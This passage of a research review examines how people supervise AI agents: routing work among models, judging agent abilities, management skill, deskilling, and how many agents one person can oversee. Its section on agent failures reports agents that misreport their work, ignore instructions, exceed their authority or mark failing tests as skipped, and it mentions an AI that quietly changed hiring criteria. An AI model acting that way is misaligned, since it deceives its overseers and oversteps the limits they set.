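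The trained managers did better than assignment by benchmark. The one that Nielsen and colleagues built averaged 77.3% across the seven benchmarks, 2.5 points more than GPT-5 alone. But it also divided up problems and wrote instructions for the other models, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from better assignment. Xu and colleagues partly separated these effects. Their manager chose a model for each step and told it whether to plan, carry out or check the work. It averaged 70.4%, compared with 67.0% when it chose models without giving them roles and 66.0% when GPT-5 filled every role. The manager was much smaller than the models it directed, and Xu and colleagues argue that a coordinator "need not be as capable" as the agents under it.

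### Picking the right model for a single question

Routers usually use the whole question, which should let them find advantages that sorting by task type misses. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks and found that, on average, only 0.22 percentage points separated the top five. Even the best fell between 10.6 and 29.4 points short of the oracle. A simple method that looks up similar past questions and uses what worked on them did about as well as much more complex ones.

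Lu and colleagues think that routers mostly learn which models are strong in general, not which will succeed on a particular question. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, found the same weakness in a test with 20 small models. On questions that at most three of the models could answer, two leading routers picked a successful model less than a quarter of the time, compared with at most 15% for choosing at random. Shihab and colleagues tested eight small models and found that the best router recovered only 7.5–14.4% of the oracle's gain, depending on the benchmark.

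Some of the oracle's apparent gain is luck. A model may answer a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, so an oracle that picks from several models' answers benefits from the extra attempts. *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (Chen, 2026) measured this by having three models attempt 500 mathematics problems 30 times each. Two of them were right 96.1% of the time. Asking one of these two three times was as likely to produce at least one correct answer as asking all three models once. Always using the model with the best record on each problem would have added only about 1.3 points to the better model's score.

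Luck explains less of the gap between the best router and the oracle when the models are weaker. When Lu and colleagues repeated one of their tests with ten attempts per question, counting a model as successful only if most of its attempts were right, about 93% of the gap remained. They also gave eight routers ten times as much training data, along with other improvements, which added only 1.24 points on average. They suggest that a router may need to see how a model begins a task before deciding whether to trust it. A supervisor can get this kind of information by reading the start of an agent's trace, though that takes time.

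For coding agents, the evidence suggests that the strongest one is usually the right choice. *Scrouting* (NS, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) examined public results from three benchmarks in which agents fix problems in real software. Among leading models from different companies, the strongest model also solved 90–93% of the tasks that a weaker model solved. If the weaker model solves half of all tasks, it succeeds where the strongest model fails on 3.5–5% of all tasks. Gaining those tasks would be worthwhile, but none of the routers tested could reliably beat always using the strongest model.

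Knowing the agents can still save money, because the supervisor only has to recognize when a cheaper one is good enough. NS and colleagues built a system in which a small model explores the code and writes notes, then a router picks one of four larger models to fix the problem. The system solved 159 of 266 tasks, while the best single model solved 158 at about five times the cost per solved task. But using the cheapest of the four models for every task, with the notes, worked just as well, so the saving didn't depend on the router's choices.

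## How accurately do people judge what AI agents can and cannot do?

Shoresh and Loewenstein trained their chess manager on the results of both players' suggested moves. A supervisor rarely gets such complete evidence. A developer who gives a bug to agent B learns how B did, but not how agent A would have done. The developer may also see only a dozen results before new versions replace both agents, and has to build a mental model of each agent from those few results.

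In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), people using AI agents for the first time judged what the agents could and couldn't do mostly from how tasks turned out, not from clear signs in the agents' interfaces. One participant had expected to supply source material for a set of slides and was surprised when the agent did all the research itself.

### How much should one result change?

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, says how far each result should move an estimate. Suppose a developer's first impression of an agent carries as much weight as n earlier tasks, of which s succeeded. If the agent then succeeds on k of m real tasks, the developer should put its success rate at

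(s + k) / (n + m).

If a developer's first impression of an agent carries as much weight as seeing it succeed at 8 of 10 tasks, one failure should lower their estimate of its success rate from 80% to 73%. If the impression carries only as much weight as 4 successes in 5 tasks, the same failure should lower the estimate to 67%.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, compared people with this rule. They wrote an AI's answers in advance so that it would be right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about pictures. Each of 240 participants did ten items of each kind. For each item, they chose whether to answer it themselves or let the AI do it, and then saw the correct answer. Before each kind of task, participants also said how one right or wrong answer would change their opinion of the AI,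 and the researchers used this to estimate n for each person.

People revised their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as the rule required. At that rate, the developer who should lower their estimate from 80% to 73% would lower it only to about 76%. People who thought the AI was more accurate let it answer more often.

Opinions also carried over from one kind of task to the next. People who rated the AI 10 points higher at the end of one task rated it 3–4 points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues count this as an error, because the tasks were unrelated and so was the AI's accuracy on them. With real agents, some carry-over makes sense, because a model that is strong at mathematics is often strong at coding too. But it is hard to know how well a result on one task predicts performance on another, and most of what people know about that comes from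 working with other people.

### Easy for people, hard for AI

A person who can solve a hard calculus problem can almost certainly do simple arithmetic, so we think much less of an accountant who gets a simple sum wrong than of one who misses an obscure tax rule. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people judge AI the same way, a habit they call "human projection".

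One study used 414 school mathematics problems. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of them and the average person 67%, but ChatGPT was no more likely to fail on the problems that people found hard. The researchers then paid people for accurate predictions of whether another person or ChatGPT would solve a problem. For each additional percentage point of people who got a problem wrong, the predicted chance of success fell by 0.65 percentage points for another person and 0.32 points for ChatGPT, though it should not have fallen for ChatGPT. People also lost more confidence in ChatGPT when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

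In a further experiment, people practiced assigning work. The researchers chose one set of problems that were easy for people and another that were hard, with these success rates:

| | Easy for people | Hard for people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 78% | 23% | 50.5% |
| ChatGPT | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| Better choice for each set | 78% | 66% | 72% |

Each participant made 60 assignments and learned after each one whether their choice had succeeded. A color showed which set each problem came from. They then made a final assignment for each set. Of the 59 people who worked with a human-like version of the AI, 55% assigned both sets correctly, and 34% assigned both to the AI. After seeing ChatGPT beat people at hard problems, participants could naturally assume that it would also beat them at easy ones.

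Projection also affected opinions of a real chatbot that gives parenting advice. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents equally useless answers that differed in how reasonable the misunderstanding seemed. A chatbot asked which car seat to buy might explain where to install one, or, less reasonably, recommend baby food. The less reasonable mistakes lowered parents' estimates of the chatbot's performance by 80% more than the more reasonable ones did, although most of its answers were good.

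*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with 577 people, found less sign of projection. Each person saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, with one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. People then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. More errors lowered the average bid, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. But people who had seen errors on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and those who had seen errors on complex ones bid 25, a difference that could be due to chance.

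Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an unfamiliar pattern of errors if they can see it clearly, just as people don't distrust a calculator because it can't hold a conversation. But the result doesn't rule out projection, because an average bid measures how much people wanted to use the tool, and someone can bid a sensible amount overall while misjudging which diagrams it will get right.

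A supervisor also has to predict what an agent will choose when the instructions leave several options open. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) asked people to make economic choices involving risk, patience and generosity, then to predict what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a user. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also expected GPT-4o to choose much as they had, and those with more experience of AI predicted no better. A developer who would have searched the shop's code for a second copy of the tax calculation may assume that the bug agent did so.

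### One general ability or several?

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) studied whether people notice that an AI is better at some subjects than others. In January 2023, 203 online workers each answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, they estimated their own score and the score of either an "AI system" or another person. The researchers picked language models that were about as accurate as the people on each topic, so any difference in the estimates came from what the workers believed about AI.

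A third of the workers never saw the true scores. On average, they rated the AI 3.0 points above themselves but rated other people only 0.8 points above themselves. The other workers saw the true scores after every set, and their estimates changed quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. Even at the end, they rated the more accurate AI about 0.6 points above people who had done equally well.

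The workers did learn something about the AI's strengths and weaknesses, because a statistical model with a separate ability for each topic matched their estimates better than a model with one general ability. But they expected an AI that was good at one topic to be good at the others, much more than they expected this of a person. After one round of questions, they therefore lowered their estimates of the less accurate AI on all four topics, although they had already been underestimating it in mathematics and video games.

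A supervisor who made the same mistake would rank agents from best to worst and overlook that an agent that was weaker overall was better at writing tests. Kelly and colleagues used trivia to test models that are now very old, and gave feedback on only four sets per topic. Biswas and colleagues found a similar tendency in 2026, but they used scripted answers instead of a live model.

*Assistant or Actor?* (2026) studied 20 university students who did five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent. The students set their trust separately for each task. They gave OpenClaw wide freedom to offer advice but wanted to confirm any action that other people would see or that they couldn't undo. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier evidence, because how much freedom to give an agent depends on how much harm a mistake would do as well as how likely it is. The students could have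 had a single opinion of OpenClaw's ability and still set different limits. The study recorded how successful they thought OpenClaw had been, but didn't test whether they could predict its failures.

### Why a stronger model can do worse

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured what people infer about a language model from a single answer. Participants saw a question and estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer it correctly. They then learned whether the model had answered a different question correctly and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks, including law, medicine and keeping track of players who swap positions.

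Most people didn't revise their estimate when the pairs of questions were chosen at random. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to find pairs that would change people's minds, and used more of those. They collected 18,972 examples. According to BERT's predictions, people were more likely to revise an estimate after a wrong answer than after a right one.

After seeing a model answer one question, people sometimes revised their expectations in the wrong direction, even for a nearly identical question. For example, the model Llama 2 correctly worked out one soccer player's position after a series of swaps, which made people more confident that it could do so again, but it then got another player's position wrong. In a smaller comparison using chemistry and logic questions, people's confident predictions were right more often about other people than about language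 models.

Vafa and colleagues use an example from mathematics to show how such mistakes can make a better model do worse. Suppose model 1 can do only arithmetic, while model 2 can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. After trying both, users give model 1 only arithmetic questions but trust model 2 with all three subjects. If there are 100 questions in each subject, model 1 gets all 100 of its questions right, while model 2 gets 200 of its 300 right, a success rate of 67%.

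Model 2 gives users 100 more right answers than model 1 but also 100 wrong ones, so they are better off with model 1 if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight real models, using BERT to simulate what users would believe. When trusting a wrong answer and distrusting a right one counted equally, GPT-4 scored highest (0.569) and the much smaller Alpaca scored lowest (0.466). When trusting a wrong answer counted 99 times as much, GPT-4 scored lowest (0.379), below Alpaca (0.392).

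That reversal is small and doesn't show that GPT-4 would do more harm. The researchers divided each model's score by the highest score it could have reached, which depends on how many questions it got wrong. With mistakes weighted so heavily, making fewer of them barely raised a model's score. GPT-4 came last because the simulated users predicted its mistakes slightly less accurately.

### The jagged frontier

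People have also done realistic work less accurately because they misjudged an AI. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 management consultants, some of whom could use GPT-4. On 18 tasks involved in developing a new shoe, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more of the work, were 25.1% faster and produced better results.

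Other consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in. The right answer depended on details in interview notes, though the spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed. Consultants without AI got it right 84.5% of the time, compared with about 65% for those with GPT-4. GPT-4 also made the written recommendations more coherent, even when they were wrong.

The researchers called the boundary between such tasks a "jagged technological frontier", because tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on either side of it. They chose a brand problem because GPT-4 would get it wrong without careful guidance, so the experiment shows the harm that misjudging the frontier can do but doesn't measure how often people misjudge it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) draws the economic conclusion that an AI's usefulness depends on both its average quality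 and whether people can find the areas where it is reliable.

### What happens after a model update?

Each new model moves the frontier of what AI can do. GPT-4 is long obsolete, and AI has since overtaken human experts at many well-defined tasks. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that the frontier is still jagged, and that reliability on long tasks is among the weak points. An update therefore changes which tasks an agent fails at but does not make its failures predictable.

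Suppose a developer has seen an agent succeed on 12 of 20 bug fixes, and the next version succeeds on 9 of its first 10. Counting all 30 results gives a success rate of 70%, which is probably too low. Counting only the new ones gives 90%, but ten tasks is a small sample. The best weight for the old results depends on how much the update changed the agent, which the developer doesn't know. That weight may also differ by type of work, since a version that fixes bugs better could be worse at writing tests.

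Supervisors take longer to learn where better agents fail. A supervisor will see five failures in about ten tasks if an agent fails half the time, but in about a hundred tasks if it fails one time in twenty. The agent may be updated before the supervisor has seen five failures.

In a theoretical model by Dreyfuss and Raux, people who project human standards onto an improving AI start using it later than they should, because its mistakes on tasks that people find easy make it look weak. Once they start, they give it too many tasks, including some that people still do better.

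He and his colleagues show with another model that an update can leave users worse off even when the AI improves. For example, suppose an AI's poor choices would cost users $16 if they let it decide, but they expect to lose only $4. Deciding for themselves costs $3 in time, so they do that. An update then halves the true loss to $8 and the expected loss to $2. Users now let the AI decide and lose $8 instead of $3.

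These are theoretical results, and neither study followed people through a real update. The experiments also used older models. Vafa and colleagues tested nothing newer than GPT-4, Dreyfuss and Raux used ChatGPT 3.5 for their mathematics experiments, and He and colleagues used GPT-4o. Projection is a human habit and may well outlast those models, but the experiments don't show how large the resulting errors are with the agents of late 2026.

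### What improves these judgments?

Feedback helps people judge an agent's ability, but they need a lot of it. The trivia players' estimates settled after four to six sets, or 48–72 answers with known scores, and the players still hadn't learned how much the AI's ability varied by topic. Feedback at work is also less reliable than in an experiment. If nobody notices the refund error, the developer will count the bug fix as a success and trust the agent more with the next fix.

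How the AI is presented can affect what people learn from feedback. Dreyfuss and Raux repeated their assignment experiment with another 58 people, but removed the AI's name and typing effect and described it as a "black box". In this group, 73% made the best final assignment, compared with 55% for the human-like version, and 15% gave everything to the AI, compared with 34%. The groups were small, but the results suggest that presenting agents as human teammates could make them harder to judge.

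General training in how to use AI may not help people recognize its limits. Some of the consultants with GPT-4 also received videos and documents on writing good prompts. They did slightly better work on the shoe tasks, but only 60% recommended the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those who had GPT-4 without the training. That difference could be due to chance, but the training didn't solve the problem, perhaps because it taught people how to use GPT-4 rather than where it would fail.

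Descriptions of typical failures are more promising. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) draws on 163,487 Reddit posts to list 23 kinds of failure, such as exceeding the agent's authority, misreporting what it did, or running for a long time without progress. When 73 experienced users were asked to recall failures unprompted, they often missed whole kinds that they recognized after reading a concrete scenario. Such a list could help a supervisor decide what to check, especially since users thought the most severe failures were the hardest to notice.

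Users who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than did users who considered it plausible but hadn't experienced it. Experience might teach people what to look for, or it may be that only the people who noticed a failure know they experienced it. Mittal and colleagues asked for opinions and didn't test whether reading the descriptions helped anyone catch more failures.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that every model they tested was overconfident about whether it would succeed at a task, and several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through a task with many steps. Most still predicted better than chance which tasks they would succeed on. Asking an agent how likely it is to succeed may therefore help a supervisor decide which of two tasks needs closer checking, but the supervisor shouldn't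 take a stated 90% chance literally.

A supervisor can also learn from carefully chosen practice tasks. Kelly and colleagues cite earlier research in which counterfactual examples helped people predict what an AI would do. These examples show how the AI's answer changes when a detail of the case changes. They also cite research showing that people understood an AI less well when its errors followed a complicated or partly random pattern. All of this research predates today's agents.

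The developer could try this with the tax calculation by giving the bug agent two practice versions of the shop, one with a single copy of the calculation and one with a second copy in the refund code. If the agent fixes the first version but misses the copy in the refund code in the other, it is probably weak at searching the code, not at arithmetic. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) similarly recommends that, after a real mistake, people work out what information the AI lacked. The developer could tell the agent that a second copy exists and run the task again to see whether that was all it needed.

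## Which skills make someone good at managing agents?

Two developers who understand the same three agents equally well could still get different results. One may give clearer instructions, ask for missing information sooner, or notice a wrong answer that the other accepts. Managers of people differ in similar ways, so someone who manages people well might also manage agents well.

### A leadership test with AI followers

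In *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025) tested this with 249 people. Each person led six teams of human followers and six teams of followers played by the language model GPT-4o. About half led the human teams first, and the rest led the AI teams first.

Each team had one leader and three followers, who worked on puzzles by text chat. In one puzzle, they had to identify a rare fish and work out which virus it had. Each question had five possible answers. Each member received eight clues, some of which ruled out an answer while others were irrelevant. Half of the clues were private, and followers could write only to the leader, so the leader had to collect the clues before time ran out. The leader then divided 100 points among the answers according to how likely each one was.

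Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the problems, while those one standard deviation below average solved 10%, which is close to guessing.

Leaders who did well with people usually did well with AI. The correlation between the two scores was 0.67, or 0.81 after correcting for measurement error, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correction accounts for luck, which affects a score based on only six teams.

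Part of this match reflects people's own skill at the puzzles. Before leading a team, each person solved similar puzzles alone with all the clues, and took tests of typing speed and general reasoning. After Weidmann and colleagues removed the effect of these skills, the corrected correlation was 0.69. So people who led human teams better than these skills would predict also tended to do so with AI teams.

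The researchers also looked at how leaders communicated. For each measure, the table shows how many standard deviations higher leaders scored when they were one standard deviation above average on that measure.

| | Human followers | AI followers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Questions asked | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Turns in the conversation | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Use of "we" and "us" | 0.17 | 0.16 |
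| Positive emotion | 0.25 | 0.12 |

Good leaders asked more questions and had more back-and-forth with their teams, but they didn't reliably write more. Positive emotion had the strongest link to success with people and a weaker, less certain one with AI. All these links are modest, and together the five measures explain only 8% of the differences between leaders of AI teams. The links also don't show that a poor leader would improve by asking more questions.

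Leaders of both kinds of team also did better if they scored well on general reasoning, on recognizing emotions in faces, and on a game about assigning workers to tasks. To do well in that game, players have to understand relative advantage. Age, gender, ethnicity and education made no clear difference.

Overconfident people were more willing to lead, with a correlation of 0.29 for AI teams and 0.27 for human teams. A company that lets volunteers supervise its agents may therefore attract people who overrate themselves. Leaders who judged their own performance more accurately tended to lead people better, and there was weaker evidence that they also led AI better.

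### What the test leaves out

All the AI followers used the same model and differed only in their clues, so the leader never had to decide which one was better at a particular kind of work. The puzzles were also short, so the test didn't measure how well a leader keeps track of work over a day. A developer with three agents may have to remember in the afternoon why one of them changed a file that morning.

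The followers were agents only in a loose sense, because they answered questions and took no actions. They couldn't delete the shop's orders or claim to have finished a job they had barely started. The leader also worked out the final answer personally, whereas a supervisor often receives a finished product and has to decide whether to accept it. The test therefore mainly measures how well someone gets information out of a team. It provides little evidence of how well they review work and almost none of how well they prevent harm.

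Both halves of the experiment used the same kind of puzzle and the same chat window, so some of the correlation may come from participants being good at this format. Weidmann and colleagues designed the AI version as a cheaper way to measure how well someone leads people, at $23 per participant instead of $114. They had not yet checked whether either version predicts success at work.

### Skill at working with AI

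In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Christoph Riedl and Ben Weidmann tried to separate how well a person works with AI from how well they work alone. They reanalyzed data from 667 people who had answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Most of them answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

People working alone got 55.5% of the questions right, GPT-4o alone got 71% and Llama alone got 39%. After allowing for the difficulty of the questions, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16, even though Llama alone scored lower than people alone.

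They then estimated two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI, which fit the answers better than a single ability did. The correlation between the two was only 0.34, but three questions are too few to measure a person's ability well. Among people who answered six questions alone, the correlation was 0.64, so the two abilities may overlap more than the first figure suggests. Even in that group, at least 38% of the variation in ability with AI was unrelated to ability working alone. Similarly, in freestyle chess, players' ordinary ratings did little to predict how well they would do with an engine.

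Riedl and Weidmann think that part of the skill is working out what the AI knows and what it needs to be told. They had language models rate people's messages for signs of this. People with higher ratings did better with AI but had no detectable advantage when working alone. The chatbot also gave better replies on questions where a person did this more than usual, which suggests that it is a habit people could strengthen.

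The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for a separate skill. The ratings come from the messages themselves, and a clear message may get a better reply whatever its writer was thinking. Human raters also had poor agreement about the same conversations. Riedl and Weidmann don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

They also analyzed an older experiment in which 1,621 people either worked alone or saw an AI's answer and explanation without being able to reply. On every question the AI got wrong, people who saw its answer did worse than people who worked alone. In the chatbot data, by contrast, people improved even on questions the chatbot couldn't solve by itself. The two experiments used different tasks and AI systems, so conversation may not be the only reason for the difference. Still, a supervisor who only accepts or rejects finished work is in much the same position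 as the people who couldn't reply, and may have little chance to use this skill.

### Stating the goal, the limits and the test of success

According to *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), the management theorist Peter Drucker held that a manager who delegates a complex task should set goals and constraints, let the work proceed without intervening, and then assess the result. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) adds that the manager must specify how good the result has to be, and that this style works only with staff who are skilled enough for the job.

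The instruction "Fix the tax rounding" gives the bug agent a goal but no limits and no test of success. The developer could add that the agent must not change the discount code or connect to the live database. They could also require that a full refund on each of twenty sample orders equals exactly what the customer paid. That test would expose the refund error even if the developer had forgotten that the refund code has its own copy of the calculation.

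Such details matter more with an agent than with an employee. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* points out that employees learn the reasons behind a task from conversation and from belonging to an organization. A colleague who has dealt with angry customers already knows why refunds must match payments, but the developer has to write that reason down for the agent.

Mittal and colleagues show how often users expect more from an agent than a finished task. With the help of a language model, they found 6,623 accounts of failures in 4,367 Reddit posts. They left out cases where the agent wasn't capable of the task and looked for those where it worked in a way the user didn't expect or want. One user told an agent to make failing tests pass, and it marked the tests to be skipped. Another wanted only recommendations, but the agent started rewriting the document.

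The most common complaint, in 15.4% of the accounts, was that the agent kept running without making progress. The agent ignored an explicit instruction in 13.0%, departed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved, in 11.5%, and misreported what it had done in 10.3%. These figures measure what people post about, not how often agents fail. The 73 surveyed users had most often experienced different failures from the ones that came up most on Reddit.

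The surveyed users also described how they would work differently after each kind of failure. The most common remedy, at 36%, was to change the instructions. One user began to state exactly which parts of the code an agent could change, and another set limits on time and the number of attempts. But better instructions aren't enough, because agents sometimes ignore them. Users more often proposed restricting permissions for agents that overstepped their authority, and they proposed checking the work themselves when agents misreported it.

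Failures to follow instructions and plans fell from 31% of the accounts in January 2025 to 21% in June 2026. If agents are getting better at following instructions, the content of those instructions matters more, because an agent that follows them closely will also carry out any mistakes in them.

Even careful supervisors don't specify everything at the start. *SWE-chat* (2026) sorted real sessions with coding agents by how the user behaved. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who kept the same goal throughout and meticulously corrected the agent's output. Others made vague requests and left the decisions to the agent, or changed their goals partway through. Nitpicking can specify a task gradually, but a supervisor with three agents has to divide their attention among the corrections.

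Experienced developers have found ways to correct agents less often. For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 of these developers supervise agents on their own projects, then examined discussions among developers on Reddit. The researchers found that developers put much of their effort into planning and turn guidance they keep repeating into written instructions that agents can reuse. For example, the developer of the online shop could write the refund test once and have every later agent run it.

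### Can management skill replace knowledge of the subject?

The puzzles in the leadership test required no outside knowledge, and leaders still differed greatly after the researchers controlled for puzzle-solving skill. This supports the idea that a good manager can direct agents in an unfamiliar field. But the strongest single predictor of a leader's total contribution was how well they solved the puzzles alone.

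Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzes about 400,000 real Claude Code sessions. An AI model read each session, rated how expert the user seemed at that particular task, and judged whether the session had succeeded. A success counted as verified only if there was also firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. In comparisons of similar work, novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, while users at the intermediate level and above reached it in 28–33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

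Being a programmer mattered much less. People in software occupations reached verified success in 30% of their sessions, compared with 26% for people in other occupations. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never programmed in Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert at the task.

In sessions that produced code, managers had the highest rate of verified success, slightly above software engineers. Perhaps managing people prepared them to direct an agent. But managers may also be more likely to write that they got what they wanted, which counts as evidence of success.

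These results can't fully separate subject knowledge from management skill. The model based its expertise rating partly on how precisely users gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent or it corrected them. Someone who delegates well could therefore receive a high expertise rating. The ratings of expertise and success also came from the same transcripts.

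In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) measured the knowledge of 54 computer science students with a separate quiz and had them build a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe. Some students used an agent that edited their code, and others used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. Among students with the chatbot, those who knew more about web programming produced more accurate code. Among students with the agent, background knowledge made no clear difference to accuracy, but with either tool it affected how well students understood the code afterwards.

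So an agent can make up for a supervisor's not knowing how to do the work, at least on a small task with clear requirements, but is less able to do so when the supervisor doesn't know what a correct result looks like. An accountant who can't program could supervise the tax fix by requiring refunds to match payments. An excellent manager who knows neither tax nor programming might ask good questions, keep all three agents busy and still accept the wrong refund. The supervisor probably doesn't need to be a leading expert, since most of the advantage in Anthropic's data appeared between novices and intermediates.

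Preventing harm may require different knowledge. The accountant could get the tax right without knowing that the test agent was connected to the live database, or that emptying a table there would erase real orders. Someone with technical knowledge would have to set the agents' permissions first.

### Can people learn to manage agents?

Some people already apply what they know about managing staff to agents. In studies by Long and colleagues, senior researchers and PhD students described matching agents to tasks by background and skills, as they would with research assistants. But Long and colleagues say it is still unclear whether training based on human management improves the supervision of agents. They also note that managing people differs because it involves relationships, mutual accountability and professional development. The weaker link between positive emotion and success with AI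 followers is consistent with that difference.

Even for managers of people, there is little evidence on whether training works. Weidmann and colleagues write that most leaders receive no formal training and that researchers rarely test its effects rigorously. Their AI test could help researchers do so, because it is cheap enough to give to people before and after a course.

General lessons about AI have had disappointing results. The consultants trained in writing prompts were no better at recognizing a problem that GPT-4 would get wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled physicians trained in AI literacy. All of the physicians had this training, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it.

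Supervisors may also need training in judging their own knowledge. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites research by Fügener and colleagues in which people delegated knowledge work to AI poorly because they misjudged what they knew. A developer who wrongly believes they understand the tax rules may keep a tax decision that an agent would have made better, or approve the agent's answer without checking it.

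### Losing skills through disuse

Supervisors may gradually lose the knowledge they need to check agents. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, defines deskilling as the decline of a skill through lack of use. Each decision to delegate may be reasonable, but many such decisions together leave the person out of practice. Mitchell and colleagues relate this to the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which operators become less prepared to take over from a failing machine as the machine does more of the work.

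The best-known field evidence concerns colonoscopy, where AI can point out possible growths on the screen. In a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, experienced doctors working without AI found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics began using AI routinely and 22.4% afterward. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports several objections: the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, the study covered only 19 doctors, and detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly.

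A Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of procedures before they used AI and 27.2% after they stopped. Inexperienced doctors did so more often while they had AI but kept no clear advantage afterwards. The trial was too small to rule out a loss among experienced doctors, because its margin of error includes a fall to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study.

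The doctors in both studies also kept doing the procedure themselves. A developer who hands every bug to an agent stops practicing altogether, so they could lose more skill. For software engineering, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* found only industry usage data and people's own reports, neither of which shows that agents caused a loss of skill.

People can also fail to gain knowledge in the first place. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD review in which several studies found that people did better while they had generative AI but no better, and sometimes worse, once they lost access. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, after a task that took at most 50 minutes, students who had used the agent scored much lower on questions about their own code than those who had used the chatbot. Students who pasted in requests or accepted edits automatically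 tended to understand less. A supervisor who doesn't understand the last change will find it harder to review the next one.

The ability to delegate well may fade. *Resume-ing Control* (2026) reports interviews with recruiters, some of whom no longer chose deliberately which tasks to give to AI. One recruiter had not noticed that an AI system had changed the criteria for evaluating applicants.

Mitchell and colleagues propose that organizations rotate the people who oversee agents, teach them to recognize fatigue, and preserve their skill in the underlying work. For example, a developer could occasionally fix a bug without an agent. This takes time, and researchers don't yet know how much practice is enough. *AI as Teammate* describes deskilling as the easiest kind of skill problem to detect, because it shows up when people take a test they used to pass. But developers who always work with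 agents won't take such a test unless someone arranges it.

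## How many agents can one person supervise?

Even a supervisor who knows the agents well and gives clear instructions can attend to only one at a time. Robotics researchers studied this limit in the early 2000s, when they hoped one operator could direct several robots. They used the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can keep usefully busy. Their formula for fan-out also applies to AI agents, with some reservations.

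### The fan-out formula

The formula uses two times, both defined as averages in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005). Neglect time is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person must then spend on it before leaving it alone again. With an AI agent, interaction time includes reading its report, checking its work and giving it the next instruction.

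Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, started from the share of a person's attention that one robot takes up. If NT is the neglect time and IT the interaction time, that share is

IT / (IT + NT).

A person can handle five robots if each one takes up a fifth of their attention, so the fan-out is one divided by this share:

fan-out = (IT + NT) / IT = NT / IT + 1.

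Suppose an agent works for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention. While it works, the supervisor can spend 5 minutes on each of four other agents and return just as it stops, so the fan-out is 5. The table compares this agent with two others.

| Agent works alone for | Supervisor spends | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 5 |
| 20 minutes | 15 minutes | 2.3 |
| 120 minutes | 40 minutes | 4 |

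If a proper check takes 15 minutes instead of 5, even a third agent will spend part of its time waiting. The agent in the last row works six times as long as the one in the first but takes eight times as long to check, so its fan-out is lower. Longer runs let a person supervise more agents only if checking time grows more slowly than working time.

Writing instructions can also use up the time that autonomy saves. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that accepts its goals in formal logic and can run alone for a long time. Writing the logic might take so much effort that the operator has less free time than before.

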